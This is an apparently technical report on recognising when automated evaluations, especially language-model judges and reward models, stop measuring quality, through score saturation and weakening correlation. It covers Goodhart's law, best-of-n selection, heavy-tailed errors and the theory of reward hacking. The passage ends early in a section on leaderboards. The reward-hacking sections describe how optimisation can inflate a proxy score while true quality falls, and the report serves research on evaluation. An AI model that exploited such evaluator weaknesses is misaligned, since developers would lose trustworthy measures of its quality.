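# Score Saturation and Weakening Proxy Correlation as Signs That an Automated Evaluation Has Stopped Measuring Its Target

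## Two signs that an evaluation has stopped measuring its target

An automated evaluation uses a computed score in place of a judgement of quality that would take more effort to obtain. AI developers use these scores to compare models, to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and as the reward in training. A score can fail as a measure of quality in two ways that are detectable in the data. Results can cluster at the top of the scale, so that good and better work get the same score. Or the score can keep changing while quality changes in a different direction or not at all.

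Both signs appear in this fictional example. A company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. Before each release, a *language-model judge* (a language model prompted to rate outputs) scores the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and tone. The company also pays experienced support staff to score the answers to a fixed set of 50 questions on the same scale. The table gives the results for three releases, in order.

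| Dimension | Judge's mean | Answers to which the judge gave a 5, out of 50 | Experts' mean | Rank correlation of judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3, 4.7, 4.9 | 24, 38, 46 | 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 | 7, 13, 21 | 3.4, 3.5, 3.3 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Tone | 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 9, 10, 12 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 0.65, 0.66, 0.63 |

The third release scored 5 for clarity on 46 of 50 answers, so even a perfect fourth release would beat it by no more than chance could produce. On accuracy, the judge's mean rises by 0.8 points, but the experts' mean has hardly moved, and the judge's ranking of the answers resembles theirs less with each release. The tone scores show little sign of either problem.

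### Terms

The judge's rating is the *proxy score*, the easily obtained automated number that the evaluation computes. A test pass rate or a learned reward can also serve as a proxy score. The *target* is the quality that the score is meant to measure (in training, researchers usually call it the "true reward"). The experts' marks are *reference labels*, trusted measurements of the target on individual items, which take a lot of effort to collect. Reference labels can also come from a later outcome, such as whether the customer had to write in again. Accuracy, clarity and tone are *evaluation dimensions*, aspects of quality that are scored separately. Separate scores are useful here because the judge's average over all three rises from about 3.8 to 4.3, and neither problem is visible in that average.

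Medicine has the same arrangement. The trusted test of insulin sensitivity is a clamp procedure, in which trained staff infuse insulin and glucose into a patient's blood until both hold steady. It is slow, costly and invasive, so large studies use indices calculated from simpler blood tests. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) examines how researchers check those indices against the clamp. Most of its warnings also apply to language-model judges.

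The *ceiling* is the highest score that any system can reach in practice. It can be lower than the nominal maximum. If three questions in a hundred have a wrong answer key, for example, a perfect system scores 97. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* only when the best systems' scores differ by no more than measurement noise and are close to the ceiling. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark shows *stagnation*, which may end when someone builds a better kind of model. Saturation and stagnation are harder to tell apart in practice. The true ceiling is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far, which automatically puts the leading system at the ceiling. Their numerical saturation index can also be high for either saturation or stagnation.

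*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people or training procedures select for a high proxy score. The company applies a little whenever it keeps a change to the assistant's instructions because the judge's mean went up. It applies more if it has the assistant draft ten answers and send the highest-scoring one, and still more if it trains the assistant on the scores. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further gains in the proxy score come with losses in the target. In the last step on accuracy, the judge's mean rises from 3.8 to 4.2 while the experts' mean falls from 3.5 to 3.3, which would be overoptimisation if the drop is more than noise.

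### What a correlation measures

A correlation coefficient condenses into one number, between −1 and 1, how far two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient works on the values themselves. Write $x$ for the judge's score on an answer, $y$ for the experts' score on the same answer, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two averages. The standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ measure how widely each set of scores spreads around its average (each is the square root of the mean squared distance from it). Then

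$$r=\frac{\text{mean of }(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)\text{ over all answers}}{s_x\,s_y}$$

The top of the fraction grows when answers that the judge scores above its own average also score above the experts' average. The bottom adjusts for the spread of both sets of scores. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* (Miot, 2018) explains that squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one set that goes along with variation in the other, so an $r$ of 0.7, which sounds high, corresponds to 49%.

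Pearson's coefficient reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. Rudvik and Månsson got 0.78 for a simulated relationship that was perfectly ordered but curved, and they show that one or two odd measurements can change the coefficient substantially. Spearman's coefficient mostly avoids these problems by replacing each score with its rank before applying the same formula. Kendall's coefficient compares answers two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the two raters order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. In Miot's example, a coefficient of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. That interpretation assumes there are no ties, but a five-point scale produces many.

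Ranks discard all information about distances. Two popular insulin indices, HOMA-IR and QUICKI, use the same two blood values and put patients in exactly opposite order (one measures resistance, the other sensitivity), so their rank correlations with the clamp must be equal apart from the sign. Studies have nevertheless disagreed about which index correlates better with the clamp. Rudvik and Månsson regard further comparison as pointless.

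All three coefficients depend on the set of outputs as well as on the judge, and a set with a wider range of quality will generally give a higher coefficient. A *proxy-target correlation* therefore means little without knowing which outputs it was computed on. If the set mixes easy and hard questions, a judge can get a high correlation just by giving lower scores on the hard ones. The *within-prompt correlation* removes that advantage by comparing different answers to the same question. The *system-level correlation* uses each system's average score, and it can be high even when the judge is poor at scoring single answers, because errors cancel in the averages.

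Range also explains why the clarity row is hard to interpret. Its correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but by the third release the figure depends almost entirely on where the experts placed the four answers that did not get a 5. If every answer had gotten a 5, the correlation would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a real case, with a judge and 16 human experts scoring on a 1–5 scale. Where both gave scores near the maximum, there was little variation left for a rank comparison. The judge came within one point of the experts' mean in most cases, but that is easy when all the scores are close to 5.

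### Lost resolution and lost validity

When scores pile up at the ceiling, that is evidence that the evaluation has lost resolution and can no longer separate good outputs from better ones. Anyone can check for this after every run using only the scores. A falling correlation is evidence of lost validity, meaning that the score no longer tracks the quality it stands for. Detecting this requires enough recent reference labels for the current system's outputs. With 50 answers, sampling alone can move a correlation by 0.1 or more, so any alarm threshold has to allow for that variation.

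Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. If the benchmark was valid, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that the systems have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when the scores converge because the test is too small or too shallow to detect differences that still exist. The scores look the same in both cases. In the fictional company, the experts also give clarity 4.8, which suggests mastery; if they had given it 3.9, the same column of 5s would be a warning. Even the 4.8 isn't conclusive, because the experts use the same five-point scale and their scores can reach the ceiling too. Asking them to compare answers side by side would be a better check.

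A high correlation does not guarantee that the scores themselves are accurate. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly because neither a constant offset nor a change of scale affects Pearson's coefficient. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) represents offset and scale separately, modeling the human score as $\alpha + \beta j$ plus random scatter, where $j$ is the judge's score. The judge's scores roughly match the human scores on average if $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1, but two judges that differ only in $\alpha$ have the same correlation with the human scores.

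A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human ratings even when the judge often gives different labels. *Cohen's kappa* measures how often two raters give the same label, beyond what chance would produce. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a kappa test against the level of agreement among the humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medical settings, found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. It also recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately, because high correlation does not guarantee agreement.

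*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports how two small judge models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high. Yet when LLaMA-3-8B scored each answer three times, it gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them. Both models are well behind current ones, so the size of these errors doesn't indicate how large a current judge's errors would be. Even so, running any judge again can show only that its scores are stable, not that they are correct.

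A wrong level matters to a company that releases only if mean accuracy is at least 4, but it may not matter to one that only wants to know which of two versions is better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay-scoring judges, found that a judge's severity affects absolute uses of its scores. Correcting for severity did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with humans. The largest reversal in that ranking was 0.029, below the 0.107 threshold for ruling out chance.

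That reassurance applies only when the error is about the same across the scale. Rudvik and Månsson consider a constant bias in a surrogate measure harmless, but a bias that varies over the range can create false differences between groups. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) seems to contain an example of the second kind. A decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code, and a language model then tidies the result. A judge and one human rater ranked the outputs in similar order (Spearman coefficient 0.77), but the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores, which the rank correlation alone would not have revealed. Almost all of the disagreement came from the scores for raw code. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and nobody had validated either the rater or the judge, so it is unclear which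 of them is wrong.

Taken together, the two signals leave several explanations open in each combination.

| | Correlation steady | Correlation falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores spread out** | The evaluation still works for ranking. The level of the scores may be wrong all the same. | Systems have picked up habits that the judge rewards and experts do not. Or outputs have changed in kind since anyone last checked the judge. Or the experts have changed their standards. |
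| **Scores bunched** | The task is nearly mastered, and the few low marks still go to the weaker answers. Or the items are too easy, or flawed items hold every system at the same practical maximum. If the bunching is far below the ceiling, the systems may share a limitation, or noise may exceed their differences. | Too little spread remains for a correlation to register, though the judge is as good as before. Or almost any output now earns top marks, whatever its quality. |

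Tone belongs in the top left cell, accuracy in the top right, and clarity in the bottom right. The figures in the bottom right cell fit both the harmless explanation and the worst one.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure deteriorates under pressure is older than its use in AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Campbell's law, which may be older, similarly says that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audits of British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number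 that people try to hit, which this report calls the proxy score.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

- **Regressional:** choosing the outputs with the highest proxy scores also chooses those in which the measurement error was most generous, so their quality falls short of their scores.
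- **Extremal:** selection leads to outputs unlike those on which anyone observed the relationship, and there the relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** whoever relies on the measure intervenes in a way that changes the score, or the causes behind it, without the usual change in quality.
- **Adversarial:** another party with goals of its own adapts its behaviour to the measure.

The regressional variant is unavoidable for any inexact measure, and several variants can operate at once. In the fictional company, the results in the accuracy row could arise because the company kept whichever version got lucky marks, or because answers have grown longer and more confident than any the experts saw at the first release. The clarity row may not involve Goodhart's law, because real improvement also pushes scores toward the top of a scale.

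A falling correlation also doesn't prove that somebody gamed the measure. A scientist has an h-index of $h$ if $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each, and universities use the figure in hiring and promotion. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tracked its Kendall correlation with scientific awards among highly cited physicists. The correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 but had dropped to 0.00 by 2019. The average number of coauthors per paper in this group rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Some of that increase may come from researchers seeking citations, but very large experiments would have the same effect even if nobody cared about the index. Large collaborations don't fully explain the decline, which remained when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors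 per paper. A version of the index that divides each paper's citations among its coauthors did hold up. Averaged over four fields and two databases, its correlation with awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, while that of the ordinary h-index fell from 0.27 to 0.16. Both versions were compared with the same awards, so a problem with these reference labels is unlikely to explain the drop.

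## What theory predicts about ceilings and weakening correlations

A ceiling lowers a correlation even when the judge is as good as before, and this may be all that happened to the fictional company's clarity scores. The size of the effect is easy to calculate.

### The effect of a ceiling

Imagine first a judge whose scale has no upper end. Call its score $X$ and the target $Y$, and rescale both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are *jointly normal* with correlation $r$, which means that both follow bell curves and that

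$$Y = rX + e,$$

where $e$ is normally distributed scatter that has nothing to do with $X$. Now let the scale end at $c$. Every answer that would have scored higher gets exactly $c$, so the recorded score is $\min(X,c)$.

The top of the fraction in Pearson's formula is the covariance. Because $e$ is unrelated to $X$, the covariance of the recorded score with $Y$ is $r$ times its covariance with $X$. For a normal variable, that second covariance equals $\Phi(c)$, the share of answers below the ceiling (the general result is Stein's lemma). The intuition is that a small improvement changes the recorded score only for answers that are still below the ceiling. The target's standard deviation is still 1, so

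$$\text{correlation}=\frac{r\,\Phi(c)}{\text{SD of }\min(X,c)}.$$

With $\varphi(c)$ for the height of the bell curve at $c$, the square of that standard deviation is

$$\Phi(c)-c\,\varphi(c)+c^2\,(1-\Phi(c))-\big[c\,(1-\Phi(c))-\varphi(c)\big]^2.$$

If the correlation without a ceiling is $r=0.70$, a ceiling at $c=0$ gives half the answers the maximum score and lowers the correlation to $0.70\times0.5/0.584$, or about 0.60, where 0.584 is the standard deviation of the capped scores. A ceiling at $c=-1$ gives 84% of the answers the maximum score and lowers the correlation to about 0.42.

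| Answers at the ceiling | Correlation | Pairs of answers tied at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | none |
| 16% | 0.68 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 25% |
| 84% | 0.42 | 71% |
| 95% | 0.28 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 98% |

The correlation is a late sign of saturation. By the time half the answers have the top score, a quarter of all pairs are tied there and the judge can no longer rank them, yet the correlation has dropped by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 50 answers. Counting the top scores would reveal the problem much sooner.

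We can also apply the formula to the fictional company's results if we treat its rank correlations as Pearson correlations and ignore the coarse five-point scale. On clarity, the first release has 48% of answers at the top and a correlation of 0.60. The ceiling alone would lower the correlation to about 0.48 at the second release and 0.33 at the third. The observed values are 0.45 and 0.20, and with 50 answers those differences could be due to chance. On accuracy, the share of top marks rises only from 14% to 42%, which would lower the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.64. It fell to 0.25, so the accuracy judge has a problem that the ceiling can't explain.

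### Range restriction

A correlation also falls when the outputs become more alike. Suppose that someone keeps only the outputs in the top 10% by proxy score. Among these, $Y=rX+e$ still holds with the same slope and the same scatter, but $X$ varies less. Write $u$ for its standard deviation in the selected group as a fraction of the original one. The variance of the target in that group is $r^2u^2+1-r^2$, and the correlation becomes

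$$r_{\text{selected}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{r^2u^2+1-r^2}}.$$

This is Thorndike's formula for range restriction, which psychologists use when they have job performance data only for the applicants a company hired. For the top 10% of a normal distribution, $u$ is 0.41, and a correlation of 0.70 becomes about 0.37.

The same formula applies, with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, when selection is by quality. A team that switches from grading a mixture of weak and strong systems to grading only strong ones may therefore find a much lower correlation with an unchanged grader. Halving the spread of quality lowers a correlation of 0.70 to 0.44, but improving every system by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A team that knows $u$ can invert the formula to estimate the correlation over the old range. This correction assumes that the slope and the scatter are the same among the best outputs as among the rest,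 which may be false when a proxy is weakening.

Reliability statistics have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines the KR-20 coefficient, which measures how consistently the yes-or-no items of a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. Its verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.522, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523. If 0.52 were the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would be equally unreliable. In Zhu's simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, widening the range of answer quality was enough to raise the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate and a wide range of answer quality got almost the same coefficient (0.457) as a judge with a 10% error rate and a narrower range (0.451).

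### How much an item can tell about a strong system

Saturation can also be analysed item by item. *Item response theory* gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. In the common two-parameter version,

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},\qquad I(\theta)=a^2\,P(\theta)\,(1-P(\theta)).$$

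$P$ is the probability that the system passes the item. $I$ is the *item information*, which measures how precisely the result estimates the system's ability. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

With $a=1$, an item that a system passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information, about 25 times as much as the 0.0099 from an item it passes 99% of the time. A hundred of the harder items give a standard error of 0.2, and matching that would take about 2,500 of the easier ones. If a new system is half a unit of ability better, its expected raw score rises by 12 on 100 of the harder items but by only 0.4 on 100 of the easier ones.

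A benchmark can keep all its items and still lose nearly all its power to compare the leading systems, because it lacks items that would separate them. Adaptive tests try to avoid this by choosing items close to each system's level. An item with a wrong answer key is worse than an easy one. A better system is no more likely to pass it, so it provides no information at any level, and it may even count against the better system. These information values depend on the two-parameter model's assumptions that there is a single ability and that items have no dependence beyond it. Both assumptions are doubtful for a benchmark that mixes skills or asks several questions about one text.

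### Selecting the best of *n*

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is *best-of-n selection*, in which a system generates $n$ outputs for a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under the normal model, $Y=rX+e$. Selection depends only on $X$, so the scatter $e$ still averages zero in the chosen outputs, and the expected gain in the target is $r$ times the expected gain in the proxy.

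With $r=0.70$, the best of 10 is 1.54 standard deviations above average in score and 1.08 in quality. For the best of 100 the two figures are 2.51 and 1.76, and for the best of 1,000 they are 3.24 and 2.27. The gain in score never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n, so each further gain takes far more draws than the last. Quality never falls, but the score increasingly overstates it, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant.

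By Thorndike's formula, the correlation among the selected outputs falls to 0.37 in the top 10% by proxy score, 0.29 in the top 1% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that under the normal model it eventually reaches zero, but extremely slowly. Selection can therefore still be working well when the correlation among highly selected outputs is weak.

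A ceiling on the proxy weakens selection more than it weakens the correlation. When half of all outputs have the top score, the correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, but the expected gain in quality from choosing the highest-scoring of 10 outputs falls from 1.08 to 0.56. The choice is almost always random among tied outputs, so drawing a hundred more adds almost nothing.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

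The normal model cannot explain an actual decline in the target. One possible explanation is that the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If errors are normal, an output with an extraordinary score most likely has both high quality and a favourable error, because either alone would have to be extremely rare to produce that score. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is a single enormous error, so the score contains almost no information about quality.

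Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, made this precise for a proxy that is the sum of the target and an error. They consider the average target among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit. The average returns to its value for unselected outputs if four conditions hold:

- The error is independent of the target.
- The target has a finite average.
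- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is.
- The target's own tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

If the error is instead independent of the target and has a tail lighter than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit, the target's average value rises without limit.

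In the heavy-tailed case, the target first rises and then falls back to its starting point, though neither theorem predicts that it ends up lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same decline in terms of correlation. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the correlation among the top scores becomes negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough lower limit of $\sqrt{1/r^2-1}$ on the fraction selected, where $r$ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.9 then allows selecting only about the top half, and safely selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995.

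These results are about limits, but a company draws 10 or 100 outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a formula for any finite $n$. Let $Q(u)$ be the average target of outputs at rank $u$ by proxy score, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The expected target of the best of $n$ is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ moves toward the top as $n$ grows. At $n=64$, nearly half of it falls on the top 1% of outputs. More draws can lower the target only if $Q$ itself turns down somewhere. For a target with a maximum, Gui and colleagues derive what happens as $n$ increases without limit:

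| Error in the proxy score | Target of the selected output |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all outputs | Rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (tail shrinks exponentially) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t, Pareto or log-normal (heavy tail) | Returns to the average of a random output |
| Normal, with a spread that depends on the target | Approaches the target value at which the spread is largest |

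In the last row, the outcome can be worse than choosing at random, even without a heavy tail. If the judge is most erratic on bad answers, the most extreme scores will come from bad answers. The correlation over all outputs can easily fail to show this. In one simulation, selection eventually failed even though the rank accuracy was 0.828.

The error can also depend on the target in other ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the target, but is nonzero only for outputs of middling quality, so selecting for extreme scores returns middling outputs. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors tend to accompany low values of the target, and a lighter tail makes the target fall faster, the reverse of the usual relationship. The rule that only heavy tails are dangerous is therefore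 safe only when the error is independent of the target, and nobody has good reason to assume that about a language-model judge. An answer's length or flattery, for example, could easily affect both its quality and the error in its score.

Evidence on real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked approximately normal on text from a chat model, but one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, yet overoptimisation has still occurred in training experiments with similar models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the target. The target may not be normally distributed either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots the rewards it used as the true standard, for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts.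 These rewards depart from the normal curve, particularly in the tails.

Gui and colleagues also looked for the downturn directly. They drew 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and had reward models select among them. When the models were given the question, no curve had a statistically supported decline. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Its top-scoring 1% of answers had become worse than average, as the formula requires. The clear decline disappeared when a masked question replaced the missing one, so lack of information can't be the whole cause. Across a wider set of public data, the failures were rare and all in code generation.

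### Training against a heavy-tailed reward

Training can move a model much further than selection can. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a developer trains a language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of an output.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed reward can defeat this penalty. For any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward while staying within that limit. (A *policy* is the rule, here a language model, that determines the probabilities of actions.) Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Its average quality can be no better than the original's. This part of the argument doesn't assume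 independence. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think that the reward and the divergence would more likely increase together.

Best-of-n cannot exploit the penalty in this way because it can only return outputs it has drawn. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the reward best-of-n reaches grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$ for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. This limits how extreme the score gets but does not guarantee that the target improves.

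### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an imperfect proxy can be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. If a proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no plan that scores higher on it leaves fewer rooms clean, so the proxy is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

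The first proxy is safe only because the robot's plans are all-or-nothing. If the robot could act at random, it could clean the attic one day in ten and clean nothing else. That would score higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen every day (0.1 against 0), even though it is worth far less to the owner (0.1 against 1).

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that every action probability can be adjusted a little in any direction. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable on the set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action (or the transition). It holds because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state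 and takes each action. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change. The result still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit frequencies has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor rates them all equal. This may matter for language models, because the main theorem does not strictly cover them. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open set. But nothing suggests that ordinary proxies are unhackable on that smaller set.

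The definition is also very strict. It does not distinguish a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 from one with 0.20, and it counts a harmful change of policy even if no training run would produce it. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a proxy seems reasonable to people because it tracks the target on ordinary behaviour. They fix a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training, and call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with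 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. A policy can lose some true reward during training without counting as a hack, as long as its true reward stays above the base policy's.

In one traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But automated cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed fast while other drivers waited indefinitely.

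The definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Let $G$ be the change in true reward relative to the base policy, and $\tilde G$ the change in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of new to old visit frequency, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does. The proof subtracts $r$ times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its mean can move when the frequencies change by a given $\chi^2$.

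For best-of-n selection without tied scores, the divergence is $\chi^2=(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. With normally distributed proxy scores and $r=0.70$, the bound guarantees a target gain of 0.31 standard deviations for the best of 4 but only 0.04 for the best of 11. From 12 draws on, the bound is negative, whereas the normal model predicts a gain of 1.14 at 12 draws.

A better proof would not extend the guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation, and its expression is negative in exactly the same cases. So a target can have a correlation of 0.70 with the score, but if that relation reverses near the top, the best of 12 can be slightly worse than a random pick.

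Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings: the traffic simulation, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and left the true reward below the base policy's. The researchers then added penalties for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

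| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on state–action frequencies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
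| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin result shows why it matters whether a penalty applies to actions or states. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on state frequencies penalizes that drift. For the chatbot, action and state frequencies coincide, and χ² has only a small advantage over KL. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on state frequencies did better than the χ² penalty (−10.24).

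These results favour the method because each figure uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and a developer without access to that reward could not have chosen the strength this way. The chatbot's "true" reward was also only a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

### Predicting when a particular evaluation will fail

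None of these theorems gives a date or a number of draws at which a particular evaluation will stop working. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues comes closest, but it marks where the guarantee ends, and the actual decline may come much later or never. They also construct environments where the bound is never positive even though some policy improves both rewards.

Distance from the original model is also an unreliable guide. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a model may change a lot in ways the evaluator scores accurately, or may change only a little but concentrate that change on an exploit the original model was already close to.

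A heavy tail determines the eventual outcome but may have no practical effect. Student's t-distributions with 2.5 and 30 degrees of freedom are both heavy-tailed. In simulations of up to 512 draws by Gui and colleagues, the first caused a decline at every correlation tested and the second caused none. The remaining advantage over random choice shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. At 512 draws, that factor is 0.08 for the first distribution and 0.81 for the second. By the same formula, the second would need about $10^{33}$ draws to reach 0.08.

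The opposite error is also possible, because a defect may affect only outputs that no one has tested. If the proxy is wrong only about the top one in 10,000 outputs, Gui and colleagues' bound implies that picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs can lose at most 1% of the target's range. With 10,000 outputs, that limit rises to 63%. A random sample of 50 expert-marked answers will almost certainly contain none of the affected outputs, so its correlation will look the same whether or not the defect exists. However, a team can easily score many thousands of outputs with the proxy and ask the experts to mark the highest-scoring ones.

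## Leaderboard studies of benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

We can't predict from theory when a particular evaluation will stop working, but public leaderboards show what happened to hundreds of them. A leaderboard lists the scores that different models have reached on one benchmark. It almost never includes reference labels, so it can show that scores have bunched together but not whether they still correlate with the target.

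### The first large survey

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of them had results from three or more dates. Among these, 654 benchmarks with longer records yielded 1,079 curves of the best score over time, because some benchmarks have several metrics. A clustering program sorted the curves by shape into 460 that rose steadily, 378 that rose early and then levelled off, and 241 that stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

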